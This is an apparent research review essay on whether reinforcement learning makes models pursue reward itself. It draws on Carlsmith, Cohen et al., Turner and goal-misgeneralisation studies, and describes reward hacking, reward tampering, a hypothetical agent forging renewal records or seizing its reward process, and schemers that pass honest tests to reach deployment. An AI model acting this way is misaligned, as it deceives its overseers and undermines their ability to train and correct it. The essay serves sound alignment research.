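A more serious difficulty is that pooling favours every strategy that is useful across tasks, not only aiming at reward. Careful checking, planning ahead and doing what the user intends would also have 300 data points each. A model can check and plan whatever its aim, so those two don't compete with reward-seeking. Following the user's intent does, but only episodes in which what the user wants differs from what the grader rewards can separate the two.

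Suppose 15 of the 300 episodes have a faulty grader. In those episodes, a model that aims to please the grader succeeds 80% of the time, and a model that does what the user intended succeeds 20% of the time. In the rest, both succeed 20% of the time. Overall, the first model succeeds in 23% of episodes and the second in 20%. Detecting that three-point gap at two standard errors takes about 1,500 episodes of each strategy, ten times as many as for the shared strategy. Even then, the model may learn something much narrower than a general interest in graders from the faulty ones, such as the name of the file that holds the tests.

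Pooling is a good reason to expect general strategies to beat a collection of local habits when data are scarce, but it gives little reason to expect the winning strategy to be about reward.

### What models know about graders before training starts

A model can't aim at its grader's approval unless it has some idea that a grader exists. In 2022, Cotra noted that GPT-3 could say it was a language model but couldn't reliably predict text describing its own design and training. She expected a much more capable model to find such facts as obvious as the fact that dropped objects fall. She reasoned that its tasks would include writing reward signals for other models, that it could read about its own training, and that its makers would teach it what it was because that makes for a better assistant.

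This has largely proved correct. Højmark and colleagues cite early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, that without special prompting speculated about what a hypothetical grader probably checked and adjusted their output to match. These snapshots had the concept of a grader and also used it.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether models might fake good behaviour in training, points out that human beings had no concept of genetic fitness for most of their history. Evolution therefore couldn't have given them the explicit goal of maximising it. Training a language model doesn't face this obstacle, because the model already has the concept of reward.

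But a model that learns about graders from its training text also learns about honesty, helpfulness and what people usually mean by their requests. If training builds more easily on concepts a model has already learned, these concepts have the same advantage, and developers usually do a good deal to emphasise them. General knowledge about graders also leaves out the details of any particular one. The account agent's training text may have explained that companies score agents on renewals, but not which database its own company uses for this or whether anyone checks it.

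### From the premises to a reward-seeking model

The four premises describe advantages that a reward-seeking model would have. Even if they are all true, predicting how real models will behave also requires a claim about what training will find. When Cotra writes that training "incentivizes" a behaviour, she means only that the behaviour would earn more reward. She argues separately that training would probably find it, because it would be "dangerous and brittle" to rely on a training method being powerful enough to create an extraordinarily capable model but too weak to move it away from pleasant behaviour that predictably reduces its reward.

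In current training, models often miss strategies that would earn more reward, though it is sensible not to rely on this. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up certain hacks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them.

Carlsmith makes the case for reward as a goal more directly. He calls a terminal reward-seeker a "reward-on-the-episode seeker" and compares it to an engineer who makes good parts only because they lead to good performance reviews, which are what the engineer cares about. He defines an episode as the period whose consequences training actively pushes the model to take into account. This restriction is important because he thinks people are too quick to infer that a model that wants reward within that period wants as much reward as possible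 forever.

Carlsmith accepts that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce a model that pursues reward, but he thinks the possibility is natural to take seriously for two reasons. First, goals close to reward lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a model that understands its training. Second, developers can detect and penalise goals that differ from reward. If a model has come to value curiosity for its own sake, for example, they can put it in situations where exploring lowers its score, and the updates will weaken the curiosity. No such test can weaken the pursuit of reward, because a model that pursues reward competently does whatever the test rewards. Repeated testing might therefore eliminate other goals but not reward-seeking.

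This is probably the best argument for singling out reward rather than general strategies as a class, but Carlsmith recognises an important exception. A model whose goal is exactly what the grader is meant to measure also passes every test, as long as the grader measures it accurately. He calls such a model a "training saint" and criticises Cotra's definition of playing the training game for not clearly separating it from a model that aims at the reward process. In the account agent's case, the training saint's goal is renewals, so it is at a disadvantage only in episodes where the record and the renewal don't match. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often training includes such episodes and which way the grader errs in them.

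Carlsmith also considers which goal training could most easily reach from the model's current state. A model trained on human ratings might first come to care about something like human approval. Once it learned how its training worked, a small change would be enough to make it pursue the raters' recorded judgements instead. But intended goals can be just as close. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might first learn to collect round gold things, and correcting that to coins would also take only a small change. Because training moves in small steps that follow the slope of the reward, the order in which a model acquires its concepts and goals could determine which goal it ends up with.

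### Is reward a simpler goal?

Some researchers think that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and that aiming at reward is simple. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) formalises this argument using algorithmic information theory, which measures a policy's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, policies that come close to maximising reward are simple, however complicated their behaviour looks, because the program needs roughly only a description of the environment and the reward, and an instruction to choose whatever leads to the most reward. The paper uses this result to argue that a common safeguard, a penalty for straying too far from a model that imitates people, is unlikely to prevent near-maximal reward-seeking.

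However, a short program can be extremely slow. One that searches through every possible plan for a 90-day account might take only a page to write and never finish running. Program length doesn't measure running time, but running time matters for a trained network because it has limited computation for each token.

Carlsmith gives simplicity little independent weight. His discussion concerns "schemers", models that seek reward in order to gain power later, but one of his points applies more widely. Any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward whatever its goals are, so a goal based on one of these concepts is simpler than a goal based on another only if its concept is easier to refer to. "Do what the grader rewards" is certainly simpler than fifty separate habits, but there is no obvious reason why it should be simpler than "do what the user wants". Like pooling,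 simplicity therefore favours reward-seeking over a collection of separate habits but not over other general aims.

### An agent that infers its goal from its rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more drastic conclusion with a different argument. They analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. Its designers send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent has to work out whether its goal is to bring about that satisfactory state of the world or the reward itself.

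The account agent might hypothesise that renewals are what counts, or that receiving a 1 is what counts. Ordinary accounts fit both hypotheses, but the agent could test them by forging a renewal record for a customer who has left. If a reward arrives, that is evidence against the renewal hypothesis. If somebody catches the forgery and no reward arrives, the other hypothesis still fits, because the agent received no 1. As Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that". An agent that concludes that receiving a 1 is what counts has a reason to take control of the process that sends its rewards.

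The result concerns agents that plan over the long term in an environment they don't fully know, and it needs six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a human being at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the reward itself is what counts.
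- It can test the two hypotheses against each other, and the test looks cheap whichever of them is true.
- If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve it.
- If it is possible to win a contest against less capable opponents, the agent probably will.

The last two assumptions show that the agent could succeed against human resistance, and don't affect what it would aim for. Of the others, the assumption about bias depends heavily on what the agent has experienced. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "winning is what counts" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell. An agent that works with company databases all day can easily form the second kind of hypothesis. The assumption that the agent loses little by running tests is doubtful if it cares only about the near future,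 because an experiment then uses up a large share of the time it cares about. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness as one possible remedy.

The wider problem is that the idealised agent treats its rewards as evidence about its goal from the start. A policy trained by policy gradients may never observe a reward, so it need not treat anything as evidence about its goal. The result shows what might follow once an agent reasons this way, but it doesn't show that training would produce such an agent.

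Some tasks would push a model towards thinking about reward. An agent that repeatedly faces unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each, can't do well unless it treats the score as a sign of success and tests ideas about what raises it. Training on many such games would reward the reasoning that Cohen and colleagues assume. The formal result doesn't establish whether the agent would carry that reasoning over to tasks without a visible score.

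### What sparse rewards add

Much of this case would be equally strong if rewards were frequent. Graders that score every step also make mistakes that a model can exploit, and they may make more of them, since each step adds a judgement that the model could influence. Models learn about graders from the text they are trained on, however often rewards come. The argument that tests eliminate rival goals also doesn't depend on how frequent rewards are.

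How useful it is for a model to predict its scores depends on how often and how soon rewards arrive. If a reliable grader scored each of the account agent's 200 decisions immediately, training could credit good decisions directly, and the agent would gain less from predicting the final result. But frequent scores would also make the grader easier to learn about, so a model trained on them might predict its grader more accurately even though it had less need to.

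Pooling gives the shared strategy 50 times as much data as each local habit however often rewards arrive, but sparse rewards make this advantage matter for longer. In the earlier example, a local habit needed about 300 episodes of its own task to stand out, or 15,000 episodes across all 50 types. If each episode gave twenty independent scores that bore on the habit, about 15 episodes per task would be enough, or 750 in total. Local habits would then form early, leaving fewer gaps for a general strategy to fill.

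Sparse rewards hinder the reasoning that Cohen and colleagues describe, because an agent can test theories about the source of its rewards only if it sees some of those rewards and still has time to act on what it learns. It can do this over fifty attempts at a video game with the score on the screen, but not when the only reward is a single number sent to a training script after the account has closed.

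## Why might reward never become the target?

The case for reward-seeking is based on which policy would score best. Alex Turner instead considers how each update changes the current policy, and concludes that reinforcement learning will mostly produce models that pursue things other than reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* has had two important revisions since 2022, and its comments include many of the best objections.

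### What an update strengthens

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because in ordinary English a reward is something pleasant that anyone would want. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press changes the robot's weights. The robot doesn't need to know about the button for this to happen, let alone want anyone to press it.

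While the robot puts trash away, its network is mostly processing the trash, the can and the position of its own arm. The update therefore strengthens rules like "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". It can't strengthen plans the robot doesn't have, so reward could become the robot's aim only if it already acted, at least occasionally, because it expected a button press. Turner gives a human parallel. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about friends and the nearby restaurant becomes more likely to go out for pizza again, whereas thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be makes them more likely to act for the sake of reward.

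One objection is that a robot could start out by thinking "if putting trash away leads to reward, grab it". Turner replies that, in a blue room, it could equally start out by thinking "if putting trash away leads to a blue wall, grab it", and nobody expects that. This is a good answer for a robot that starts with random weights, but a much weaker one for a language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about AI systems and their scores and very little that connects tidying with blue walls.

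Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 withdrew this as a general statement and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The correction matters because a policy gradient changes every weight that could make the rewarded action more likely, including weights that had little to do with producing it. Suppose the account agent calls a new administrator out of habit, while an internal estimate of its score also slightly favours the call. Rewarding the call can strengthen both. Reward-related computations therefore have to be present for an update to strengthen them, but they don't have to be the main cause of the action.

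### Selection, exploration and self-protection

Turner argues that training a model by selecting for policies that get reward need not produce policies that want reward. His quick argument is that evolution selected for genetic fitness and didn't produce animals that aim at it. His more careful argument is that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

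Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that if such a guarantee applied to people, it would force them to become drug addicts, since they would eventually find a very rewarding drug. The theorems assume that the learner explores thoroughly, but a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. So they don't show that a real agent will discover how to take over its reward process.

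How much protection this gives depends on how rarely the model discovers how to tamper with its score. If it tampers in one episode out of a million, and training lasts 100,000 episodes, there is about a 10% chance of it ever happening. At one in 10,000, it should happen about ten times. Sparse rewards also reinforce each discovery more strongly, because a trick that works when nearly everything else fails gets an unusually large update. Under GRPO, for example, the actions in a successful attempt get an advantage of +3 if it is the only success in a group of ten, compared with +1 if half the group succeeds.

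Turner also thinks that a capable agent would resist becoming a reward-seeker. Once the tidying robot understands the button, it can work out that pressing it would train it to press more and tidy less. If it cares about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Daniel Filan described a similar agent that gets reward for human approval. It becomes honest early in training, later realises that successful trickery would make it into a trickster, and so stays well away from it. Turner accepted this as a fair account of his view, but Filan doubted the argument because difficult tasks reward a habit of trying new things, and an agent with that habit will probably try manipulating people too. Turner answered that agents might learn to be curious only about things that don't threaten their values, much as he is curious about mathematics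 but not about a life of crime.

This part of the argument rests on demanding assumptions. Before the agent first gets reward from a trick, it must acquire a goal other than reward, understand its own training well enough to predict how an update would change it, and control its exploration. A model that learned to exploit its grader in the first week of training would not meet these conditions in time.

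### Rewards that the policy never sees

Delayed outcomes support Turner's argument in one way. The account agent never observes its reward, so it can't notice that an action increased it or learn to associate it with anything. The person eating pizza, by contrast, tastes it while the thoughts that led to it are still fresh.

Even an immediate reward is invisible to a language model unless somebody writes the score into its text, so delay is not really what keeps reward from becoming the target. A late reward only guarantees that the score can't appear during the episode.

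Language models pose a problem for Turner's argument because the same agent can still have the concept of reward. Suppose that in 1% of accounts, the agent writes that the company probably scores it on renewals, so it should call the administrator today. If those accounts renew more often, training will make this reasoning more common. The agent only has to guess roughly how the company scores it, which it can do without ever experiencing a reward.

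Turner acknowledged in his 2022 essay that he hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. In a follow-up essay in December 2025, he withdrew one of his arguments because it didn't fit that case. He had argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if thoughts about reward took hold early in training, when the system would know nothing about it. Language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen such thoughts from the first update. He now considers the direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate the clever, reward-seeking AIs in the many stories they have read. He still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

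### Small gaps and rare opportunities

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a policy with a good understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He expected gradient descent to find policies that choose actions this way over time. He thought incomplete exploration could leave a model aiming at the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

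Steven Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If an agent's first examples show task completion and reward together, it may come to want task completion, and by the time the two diverge it may be self-aware enough to keep that goal. Lukas Finnveden then pointed out that this depends on how the two diverge. If the only difference is a rare chance to seize control of the reward process, an agent could plausibly avoid it. But if human ratings differ slightly from what the developers want in nearly every episode, the agent can almost always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like, and it can't escape that incentive by avoiding one particular action.

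Finnveden's distinction explains much of the disagreement. The account agent will meet many customers who would be better off with a rival's product, and each one is a chance for training to shift it from caring about good service towards caring about renewals. It will meet very few accounts where the database is wrong about whether the customer renewed. Turner's argument therefore gives decent reason to expect that the agent won't learn to care about the database, but hardly any reason to expect that it will care about good service.

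Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as one of its inputs, becomes curious about the number, considers trying to increase it, and decides against it. Dai suggested that training would then favour a slightly altered agent that decided to try. Quintin Pope, who had helped Turner develop his view, replied that policy-gradient training doesn't work this way. If the agent never tries to increase the number, no episode shows that trying leads to more reward, so no update pushes the agent in that direction. Pope is right that an untried action can't be reinforced directly, but strengthening one action can make similar ones more likely, including some the agent has never tried.

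### Algorithms that plan

In September 2023, Turner updated *Reward is not the optimization target* to note that it addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE. A *model-free* method adjusts a policy according to how its actions turned out. A *model-based* method uses a model to predict what each action would lead to, and searches for the action with the best predicted result.

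The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that this leaves out the systems that matter. His main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations in a search tree, and a neural network estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win. The network then trains on the results of the search, which makes the next search better. Researchers call this cycle *expert iteration*. Gwern thinks the whole system clearly optimises reward. It will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, because only the win counts, and with enough search it would correct any error in the network's estimates.

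Turner agrees that a system which searches directly for the highest reward is optimising reward. But AlphaZero relies heavily on its network's estimates, and Turner thinks these may have come to favour things that usually accompany winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern regards the network as only a store of earlier search results. Kong, Ram and Yu's *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, for which the correct moves are known, and found that it played strongly but not perfectly. So the idealised case of unlimited search describes an actual program poorly. But a player who cares only about winning also makes mistakes, so we can't infer from imperfect play what AlphaZero is aiming at.

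AlphaZero is also less relevant to the account agent than the argument makes it seem. Its reward is a rule about who has won, which no move on the board can alter, and it treats the reward process as fixed when it plans. Winning is also exactly the task its designers set. An account agent that worked the same way would plan for renewals and would not edit the database.

Gwern's other argument is a stronger objection to the scope note, because it shows that a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that pursues reward. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely. Suppose instead that a network with a memory receives a record of its past rewards, and is trained with the same algorithm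 while the reward occasionally switches levers. After a switch, this network might pull the wrong lever five times and then change over, even though its weights are frozen, because it has learned to treat reward as evidence about what to do next.

The scope note therefore describes the training algorithm, which doesn't settle what sort of policy it produces. But the network with a memory, like the video-game player considered earlier, depends on seeing its rewards in time to act on them. A coding agent that runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again gets similar feedback if those tests also determine its score, but the account agent doesn't.

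Some of Turner's critics add that any highly capable agent will plan, whatever algorithm trained it, and that a planner with a good model of the world will choose whatever it expects to be most rewarding. The claim about planning is plausible, and language models already compare plans in writing before they act. But it doesn't follow that a planner will choose the most rewarding plan, because it could compare plans by another standard, such as renewals, the customer's interests or a tidy room. People plan their most important decisions carefully, yet many say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them only rewarding experiences.

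### Whose target is it?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, dislikes the title of Turner's essay because it implies that there is only one target. He says the training algorithm's target is reward, since the algorithm exists to find policies that get more of it, but what the policy pursues is an open question. Turner had quoted textbooks that describe the agent's job as maximising reward, and presented them as mistaken. Filan defended them as correct descriptions of what the whole method is for. On Ngo's reading, little of this disagreement remains, although Turner reports meeting senior researchers who confuse the two targets when they predict what a trained model will do.

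A system can select for reward even if the language model inside it doesn't pursue reward. In *best-of-n* sampling, a common technique, a language model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This works even if the language model has no information about the scoring.

Researchers keep the training methods that produce high scores and abandon the rest, and some critics expect this selection to lead eventually to methods that produce reward-pursuing policies. Turner thought that this pressure was probably too weak. It also has the limitation he described for training itself, because if a benchmark scores the task accurately, a method that produces devoted task-completers scores just as well as one that produces reward-seekers. If a model can exploit the benchmark, the pressure would favour methods that produce reward-seekers.

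### Does reward hacking refute the argument?

Language models now cheat on tests often enough that many people have asked Turner whether his 2022 essay was wrong. In a follow-up essay, he says it wasn't, because "reward hacking" covers two different things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to a set of tests. In *reward optimisation*, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner says that almost all the behaviour people have observed is specification gaming, and that his 2022 essay was about reward optimisation.

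As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks designed to lead it step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model edited the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

Turner is right that cheating on tests doesn't show that a model wants reward, as the CoastRunners agent illustrates. But the evidence doesn't show that models aren't pursuing reward. Turner's definition of reward optimisation includes choosing ordinary actions because they maximise reward, and he says that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, since different motives can produce identical behaviour. Rare attempts at tampering could mean that a model has no interest in reward, or that it wants a high score but has never gained from tampering or thinks it would be caught.

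The boundary between gaming a specification and tampering with reward is also hard to draw. In one case from discussion of the follow-up, a model that was supposed to make a program run faster overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. That is specification gaming if the timer is an input to the reward function, but reward tampering if the timer is part of the function. The same question arises when the account agent writes a 1 in the renewal database.

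Turner has said he would change his mind if someone published a result in which a model chose a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the signal itself. The model would have to do this after standard reinforcement learning and without instructions to maximise reward. This test is admirably specific but narrow. A model that constantly works out what its grader will accept, but never touches the grading code, would not meet it and could still worry developers. Experiments on models' beliefs about their graders test for this behaviour.

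### The agent that ran past the coin

The older evidence for Turner's side comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train the coin-collecting agent described earlier on an obstacle game called CoinRun. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the episode, so this was the simplest form of outcome reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

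A high score can hide this failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent still collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a script making random rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in the way.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic. Its predictions of reward rose near the end of a level and were highest just before the end wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So a single reward for touching the coin had trained a policy to go right and a critic to value the wall. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), a later study of agents in the same game, found signs that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

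Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on sparse rewards. An agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the corner of the screen, where the keys it already held were displayed. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because they were a less sparse target than the reward. If that is right, sparse rewards could push a policy towards intermediate results that come more often. The account agent might come to value the friendly replies it gets every day more than a renewal that comes only once.

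These experiments show that an agent can be trained on a perfectly accurate reward and still not pursue the thing that earns it. They are weaker evidence about whether a capable language model would pursue reward, because the CoinRun agent had no concept of a score or a grader and so could not seek reward in that sense.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Correcting the agent was harder in mazes, where one that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. Still, a few episodes that separate two possible goals can have a large effect on which one a policy learns.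 This helps Turner's argument only in part, because a few episodes with a faulty grader also separate two possible goals, and in those episodes the task is the goal that goes unrewarded.

### What makes a goal stick

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked how an agent's training history determines what it pursues later. They used PPO to train small networks in mazes, where reaching an object of a certain colour and shape earned 1 point and every other step lost the agent a tenth of a point. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. The main comparison covered 108 agents, and a larger set, which added irrelevant objects to some mazes, brought the total to 298. Brown and Young then tested each agent in 276 kinds of unfamiliar maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object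 it reached first in each of 100 attempts.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Nothing in training had taught them how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet a single score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Several things determined those preferences:

- Conspicuous features counted for more. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses were the most influential shape, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.
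- Early goals lasted. Agents still favoured features of their first object after a second stage of training in which those features earned nothing.
- If both objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature of the second object much less than it would have without the first stage.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small mathematical model. In simplified form, an agent assigns a value to each colour and shape, and the value v of an object is the sum of the two. If p is the probability that the agent goes to the object, each update changes the values of its features in proportion to

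(1 − τv) × p(1 − p),

where τ is a constant. The first factor falls to zero when v reaches 1/τ, so learning stops once the agent values the object enough to pursue it reliably.

Suppose 1/τ is 4, all values start at zero, and all features are equally conspicuous. Training on a red cross raises the values of red and cross to 2 each. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 2, so training on the red cross adds only 2 more points, split between red and cross.

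| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and the cross ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had. The order of training also matters, though Brown and Young found that it explained only a small part of the variation among their agents. Their model did almost as well when they left out training order, but much worse when they left out the first stage entirely.

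This gives Turner's argument a mechanism it had lacked. Training does little to push a model that already earns its reward through good task habits towards anything new, including reasoning about its grader. The protection is weakest on hard tasks with sparse rewards. If the account agent still loses most of its customers, its existing habits leave some reward unearned, so training can keep strengthening an additional strategy that wins a few more accounts.

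These mazes are limited evidence about language models. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, used one kind of network, and stopped after two stages. All the goals they studied were visible objects, so none of their agents could have learned to pursue the score itself. If early goals last in language models as they did in the mazes, the goals a model has learned before its first long task with a delayed reward matter a lot. For current models, those include any goals picked up from training text about AI systems that pursue their scores.

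## What decides between policies that score equally well?

Several quite different policies can tie for the highest score. Which one a training run produces then depends on other factors, including what the model was like at the start and how fast each kind of policy improves with training. The arguments for and against reward-seeking mostly cover these factors one at a time. More recent work combines them, first in a diagram and then in equations.

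### Motives that bring about their own reinforcement

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, December 2025) treats a trained AI as a mixture of *cognitive patterns*. These are any computations inside the AI that influence what it does, such as a rule for grabbing nearby trash or a desire for high scores. Training strengthens a pattern according to the behaviour it causes, so by the end of training we should expect to find the patterns whose behaviour got them strengthened.

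Mallen and Shlegeris draw this as a causal graph for an AI that learns to write code. Its actions affect how many test cases the code passes and how highly a reward model rates it. These two scores add up to the reward, which determines how much influence the pattern behind the actions will have once the AI is in use. The graph then shows what an AI could do with that influence, such as gain long-term power. To judge a motive, one finds what it aims at on the graph and asks whether an AI that pursued that aim would also increase the motive's influence.

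A motive can pass this test even if the thing the agent wants does nothing to cause reward. Suppose the account agent wants a high figure in a log file that the training script never reads. As long as it can raise the figure only by winning renewals, it earns reward and training strengthens the desire. If it learns to edit the log, it can satisfy the desire without earning reward, and training no longer favours the desire. So a motive that training favours in a weak agent can lose that advantage in a more capable one.

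If reward alone determines influence, three families of motives share first place:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence after training, or something that leads closely to it. Reward-seekers belong to this family.
- *Schemers* want something that influence would help them get, such as long-term power, and earn reward as a step towards it.
- *Kludges* are combinations of narrower motives and habits that together happen to produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

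All three behave identically in training, as long as the AI is competent. An AI that wants what its developers intended behaves the same way only if the reward is accurate.

A kludge does worse than a single general motive on unfamiliar tasks, but it could still compete with one. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that developers might use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a kludge with one motive for each would be enough.

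### What breaks the tie

Selection doesn't determine which motive a model ends up with when it favours several equally, so Mallen and Shlegeris add "implicit priors", their term for everything else that makes a motive more or less likely. They compare this to Bayesian inference, in which the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The priors set the starting odds, and selection is the evidence. If a schemer and a reward-seeker always earn the same reward, selection multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged.

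The priors favour different policies. Many long-term goals are possible, and almost any of them gives an AI a reason to scheme, so counting the possibilities favours schemers. A speed prior favours reward-seekers over schemers, which have to work out why reward serves their goals, and favours simple habits over both. A schemer that only ever earns reward in training might also lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker. Intended motives have an advantage if developers describe them prominently in the training material. Nobody has measured the relative strength of these effects, so we can't use them to predict which policy training will produce.

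As reinforcement learning continues, an AI's tendency to imitate its training text should matter less, but the AI should keep losing unused goals. In Geodesic's toy model, the choice between ways of thinking is a special case of the rich-get-richer effect.

Developers can also distinguish between motives that training rewards equally. In an "honest test", they credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts and so reveals its motive, and the developers can then retrain it. A schemer that needs to reach deployment has a reason to refuse. Such tests could remove reward-seekers but leave schemers.

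Even when training does change the AI, it can be unclear whether it changed the AI's desires or its beliefs. Suppose a well-meaning AI loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. The update might make it want to hard-code answers, or it might make it believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. Developers could correct the belief by telling the AI what they want, but this wouldn't remove the desire.

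The graph describes a single typical episode, so it leaves out the order of events. For example, an AI that loses reward a few times for a crude hack might never try the subtle version that would have earned reward. Mallen has since called the neglect of reflection the model's most important omission. An AI that thinks about its own motives might revise them, and AIs that share memories might pass motives on to one another, as people pass on culture. Mallen allows that this could be the main cause of AI motives. The omission probably matters less for an agent with a 90-day task and no memory of earlier accounts than for one that keeps notes for years.

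### Two kinds of attempt in competition

*Physics of RL*, published in March 2026, asks how fast reasoning about reward should spread. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, according to whether the model reasons about reward. Write

- p for the share of attempts that reason about reward,
- a for the success rate of those attempts, and
- b for the success rate of the other attempts, which rely on what the post calls *local skill*.

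The model's overall success rate is then pa + (1 − p)b. The difference a − b is the *skill gap*.

During training, the share p rises as long as a is greater than b. Both success rates improve in proportion to how many attempts use each approach, each at its own speed, which the post calls its *learnability*. Changes in one environment (one type of task) also partly carry over to others. This *transfer* can be stronger or weaker for the habit of reasoning about reward, for skill at using that reasoning, and for local skill.

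Changes in p are easiest to follow through its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when half of all attempts reason about reward and about −4.6 when 1% do. In the simplest version, the log-odds grow at a rate equal to the skill gap. Biologists use the same rule, called replicator dynamics, for competing types in a population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how models come to rely on a single strategy, derives a similar equation from the training update. In that equation, an attempt's probability changes in proportion to its current value multiplied by a term for how much the update favours similar attempts. The equation also includes random terms for the choice of prompts and attempts.

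### The simplest case by hand

Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts at first, and its success rates with and without this reasoning stay fixed. The log-odds must rise by 4.6 for the share to reach half. If attempts with this reasoning succeed 30% of the time and the others 20%, the gap is 0.1 and the rise takes 4.6/0.1, or about 46 units of time. (A unit is a fixed amount of training whose size depends on the learning rate.) If the success rates are 3% and 2%, the gap is 0.01 and the rise takes about 460 units.

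Reasoning about reward makes success 1.5 times as likely in both cases, but it spreads a tenth as fast when the reward is sparser. After 100 units, its share is 99.6% with the denser reward and 2.7% with the sparser one. When training is limited, sparse rewards can therefore keep a model closer to its original behavior.

Many algorithms rescale rewards, which changes the comparison. GRPO, for example, divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.4 at a 20% success rate and 0.14 at 2%, so it enlarges the gap more in the sparse case.

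| How the algorithm scales rewards | Time to reach half, 30% against 20% | Time to reach half, 3% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 46 | 460 |
| Divides by the standard deviation, very large groups | 19 | 67 |
| Divides by the standard deviation, groups of ten | 21 | 160 |
| Divides by the average success rate | 10 | 10 |

Values can be compared only within a row, because scaling also changes the size of each step. With very large groups, GRPO's scaling reduces the sparse case's handicap from a factor of 10 to about 3.5. Small groups lose much of this reduction, because most groups of ten in the sparse case contain no success, and a lone success gets an advantage of +3, compared with about +7 in a very large group. Dividing by the average success rate removes the handicap. Sparsity itself doesn't favor reasoning about reward in any row.

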